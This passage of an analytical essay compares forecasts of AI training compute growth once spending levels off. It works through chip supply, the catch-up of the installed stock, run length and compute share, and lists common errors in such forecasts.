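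Once funding stops rising, training systems grow only through the 1.4-fold yearly gain in price-performance. In this forecast, they grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and growing by the same factor again takes another 22 years, until about 2050.

One of the replies bases its forecast on the supply of chips rather than the money to buy them. It multiplies the growth in performance per square millimetre, the area of AI chips produced and the share of chips held by one company. For the three years after 2025, the projected growth is 1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5, or about 3.4-fold a year. After a slowdown in investment, the forecast has production growing 1.3-fold and chip performance 1.2-fold a year, for a combined 1.56-fold. A 2,000-fold increase would then take 17 years.

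Nesov objects that more wafers don't help a company limited by its budget, because wafers aren't getting cheaper to make. Most of the disagreement is about spending. If production grows 1.3-fold a year and the price per wafer stays the same, total spending on wafers must grow at the same rate. Nesov's estimate of 1.4-fold a year becomes 1.54-fold if spending grows just 1.1-fold a year, so the two forecasts are compatible.

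The three near-term inputs in that reply also appear in *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Dean measures AI chips in H100-equivalents, based on Total Processing Performance (TPP), and projects that the world's stock will grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. After 2027, a wafer shortage would slow the growth of chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If chips kept improving 1.35-fold a year, new computing capacity would then grow 1.69-fold a year.

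Parts of this forecast can now be checked. Dean expected a cumulative 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number sold by then at roughly 20 million. The match is partly luck, because Dean assumed a larger stock at the start of 2025 and expected it to double that year, while Epoch AI finds that it tripled. Dean also expected Rubin to reach 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, but it reached only 4 × 10¹⁵. Rubin did better than forecast on TPP per unit of area, with more than four times the H100's figure, compared with the 2.4 times Dean expected for the average chip of 2027.

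Newer forecasts show growth slowing before spending levels off. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* forecast a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 or 2029. His *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) forecasts 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 2028, even though it assumes 8-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit. The later forecast allots only 3 of a company's 10 gigawatts to the run and assumes three months of training at 40% of peak.

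| Year of model | Power used for the run | Chips | Training compute, 8-bit FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | H100 or Trainium2 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 1 GW | Blackwell | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 3 GW | Blackwell | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 5 GW | Rubin | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 7 GW | Rubin | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| 2031 | 11 GW | Feynman | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

In these figures, training compute grows 3.9-fold a year from 2026 to 2028, but only 1.7-fold a year from 2029 to 2031. The 2030 training run uses half the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* judged feasible by then. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* still argues that current trends in computing, investment and energy can continue until 2030, but it lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

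Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, measures the world's AI computing capacity in gigawatts. It projects that annual growth will slow from 3.4-fold in the past to about 2.2-fold in 2026 and 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV lithography machines. Capacity rises from 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. The *AI 2027* forecast had 435 gigawatts a year earlier. These figures measure power, so they leave out improvements in the chips. With performance per watt rising 15% a year, 1.25-fold growth in gigawatts means 1.44-fold growth in operations.

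Europe 2031's figures imply about 74 gigawatts of new capacity in 2031, which roughly agrees with a forecast reported by EnergyNow (2026). That forecast has chip production rising from 1.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 25 in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35, but it seems to count only the power of the chips. A data centre at peak draws about 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs, so 25 gigawatts of chips need roughly 61 gigawatts of data centres, and the range becomes 44 to 85.

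| Forecast | What it measures | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Slowdown After 2028* | Largest training system, 16-bit FLOP/s | 3.55-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Supply-side reply | One company's computing capacity | 3.4-fold | 1.56-fold |
| Dean | New chips, in H100-equivalents | 2.2-fold | 1.69-fold |
| *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* | Largest run, 8-bit FLOP | 3.9-fold | 1.7-fold |
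| Europe 2031 | World capacity, gigawatts | 2.2-fold | 1.25-fold |

Only the 1.4-fold rate describes flat spending. The others still include growth in the number of chips.

The slowdown may be gradual. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each tenfold increase in scale takes longer to prepare. A site that draws more than a gigawatt usually takes several years to build, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two.

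### Flat-spending arithmetic

If spending stays flat, the computation bought each year grows a thousandfold in ln(1,000)/ln(g) years, where g is the factor by which price-performance grows each year.

| Growth per year | Gain over ten years | Years for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15-fold | 4 | 49 |
| 1.2-fold | 6 | 38 |
| 1.4-fold | 29 | 21 |
| 1.5-fold | 58 | 17 |
| 5-fold (training compute since 2020) | 10 million | 4 |

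The slower rates are below those of recent AI but still fast by the standards of other technologies. Epoch AI notes that solar installations, for example, grew 1.5-fold a year from 2001 to 2010.

The first row also overstates the middle case's long-run gains. Its 15% a year includes one-time gains totaling 1.57-fold, and without them the rate is 10%. A thousandfold gain would then take 68 years, not 49.

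According to a reply under *Slowdown After 2028*, if compute growth dropped sharply by 2029, AI progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to make good use of the hardware they already have. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models such a delay using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030. It estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. These improvements would continue to add to hardware gains, though perhaps more slowly if developers have less new computing power for experiments.

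### Why the installed stock keeps growing

The stock of chips can keep growing even when annual spending is flat. When purchases have been growing fast, most installed chips are new and few are due for retirement, so a constant budget buys far more chips than are retired.

Suppose chips last five years and the computing power bought grows 2.5-fold each year (Epoch AI's current estimate) until 2030. Suppose also that spending then stays flat and price-performance grows 1.2-fold a year. In the table, the computing power bought in 2030 is set to 100.

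| Year | Bought that year | Retired | Installed at year end | Growth in installed compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 100 | 1 | 165 | 2.5-fold |
| 2031 | 120 | 3 | 282 | 1.71-fold |
| 2032 | 144 | 6 | 420 | 1.49-fold |
| 2033 | 173 | 16 | 577 | 1.37-fold |
| 2034 | 207 | 40 | 744 | 1.29-fold |
| 2035 | 249 | 100 | 893 | 1.20-fold |

Installed compute grows 5.4-fold in five years, while price-performance grows 2.5-fold. The difference, a factor of 2.2, is another one-time gain. It ends in 2035, when the last chips bought before spending levelled off, those from 2030, are retired.

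Keeping the total purchase cost of installed chips flat would require a steep cut in spending. Spending has been growing about 1.7-fold a year, so the chips bought in 2026 cost only 12% as much as those bought in 2030. Replacing only the 2026 chips in 2031, dollar for dollar, would cut annual spending by 88%. Installed compute would then grow only 7% that year, compared with 71% under flat spending.

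The size of the catch-up depends on how long chips last and how fast purchases grew before 2030. With a three-year chip life, the factor is 1.6 instead of 2.2. If purchases were growing only 1.5-fold a year before 2030, it is 1.4, so if growth slowed gradually in the late 2020s, much of the catch-up would happen before 2030. In the example, the purchase value of the installed hardware more than doubles between 2030 and 2034, and electricity demand would keep rising with it unless performance per watt improved faster than performance per dollar.

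A frontier developer can use only some of this larger stock in one training run, because chips of different ages and in different places are hard to combine. The older chips can still serve users and run experiments, which frees newer chips for training. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, the largest runs mostly use chips that are at least a year old.

### Longer runs and a larger share of compute

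Two other terms can raise the compute in a single run without raising total spending. Both have limits.

The first is running time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that frontier training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year, but would have grown only 3.2-fold if runs had stayed the same length. If both trends continue, runs will last a year by about March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. The practical limit may be shorter. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* considers three to six months reasonable, because developers still have to fine-tune a model and turn it into a product after the main run.

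Slower progress makes longer runs more attractive. The 1/ln g formula gives a best length of 9.7 months if algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.15-fold, and 22 months if algorithmic improvement also slows to 1.5-fold a year. Going from three months to nine would triple the compute in a run, but only for developers who hadn't lengthened their runs before 2030.

The other term is the share of the world's compute that goes into one run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. If the two companies started at 20% and their combined share grew by a third each year, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. So the gain from a rising share may also be mostly used up by 2030.

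Nesov's 2031 run uses 11 gigawatts. Europe 2031 projects roughly 300 gigawatts worldwide in 2030, so the run would use about 4% of that total. A share of 8% seems possible if a few companies dominate the industry. A share of 16% would probably require one company, or a government project, to put most of its computing power into a single model while still serving its users.

The next table combines these terms with the three cases. For the growing stock, it assumes a five-year chip life and purchases that grow 1.5-fold a year before 2030. The catch-up is largest in the slow case because old chips lose less of their relative value when new ones are only slightly better.

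| Gain from 2030 to 2040, with flat spending | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s per dollar | 1.5 | 4.1 | 12 |
| Share of peak achieved | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Installed stock catching up | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Longer runs | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Larger share of the world's compute | 1.0 | 2 | 4 |
| Compute in the largest run | 2.7 | 23 | 260 |
| Average growth per year | 10% | 37% | 74% |

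If growth starts from Nesov's figure of 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, the largest run of 2040 would use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the slow case, 2 × 10³⁰ in the middle case and 3 × 10³¹ in the fast case. The fast total requires five separate things to go well, so it is less likely than the fast case for price-performance alone.

The middle case's 23-fold gain is close to the 29-fold that Nesov's growth rate of 1.4-fold a year gives over ten years. But recurring progress contributes only a factor of 2.6, and the remaining factor of nine comes from gains that can't be repeated, so growth in the middle case falls to 10% a year after 2040. If spending stayed flat throughout, repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take until the late 2080s in the middle case, compared with about 2050 at Nesov's rate.

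The slowdown could be milder. Nesov suspects that much of the historical trend also came from one-time gains, and future engineers may find more new ones than the 10% a year for unnamed design improvements allows.

### Common errors

Most errors in these forecasts leave visible signs.

| Error | How it shows in the forecast |
|---|---|
| Using peak speed as delivered speed | Training runs come out 2.5 times too large if developers achieve 40% of peak |
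| Mixing number formats | Progress jumps at one chip generation: Rubin equals 4 H100s at 16 bits, but 17.5 if each chip uses its shortest format |
| Extending a one-time gain | The last years imply something impossible, such as numbers a quarter of a bit long by 2040 if formats keep halving every four years |
| Counting one gain under two names | The implied share of peak performance rises above 100% |
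| Fitting a trend to part of a generation change | The rate depends on the dates chosen, from 7% to 97% a year in Epoch AI's 2023–2025 data |
| Applying a chip's price cut to a whole data centre | Lower margins appear to give a fourfold gain instead of 1.5-fold or less |
| Confusing installed compute with sales | The growth rate is too high for new chips: installed compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, but sales now grow 2.5-fold |

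A quick way to find such errors is to convert the last year of a forecast back into bits, gigawatts and dollars. For example, fivefold yearly growth in training compute from 2030 to 2040 would multiply compute by about 10 million. In the middle case, compute grows 23-fold with flat spending, so spending would have to rise more than 400,000-fold to make up the difference.
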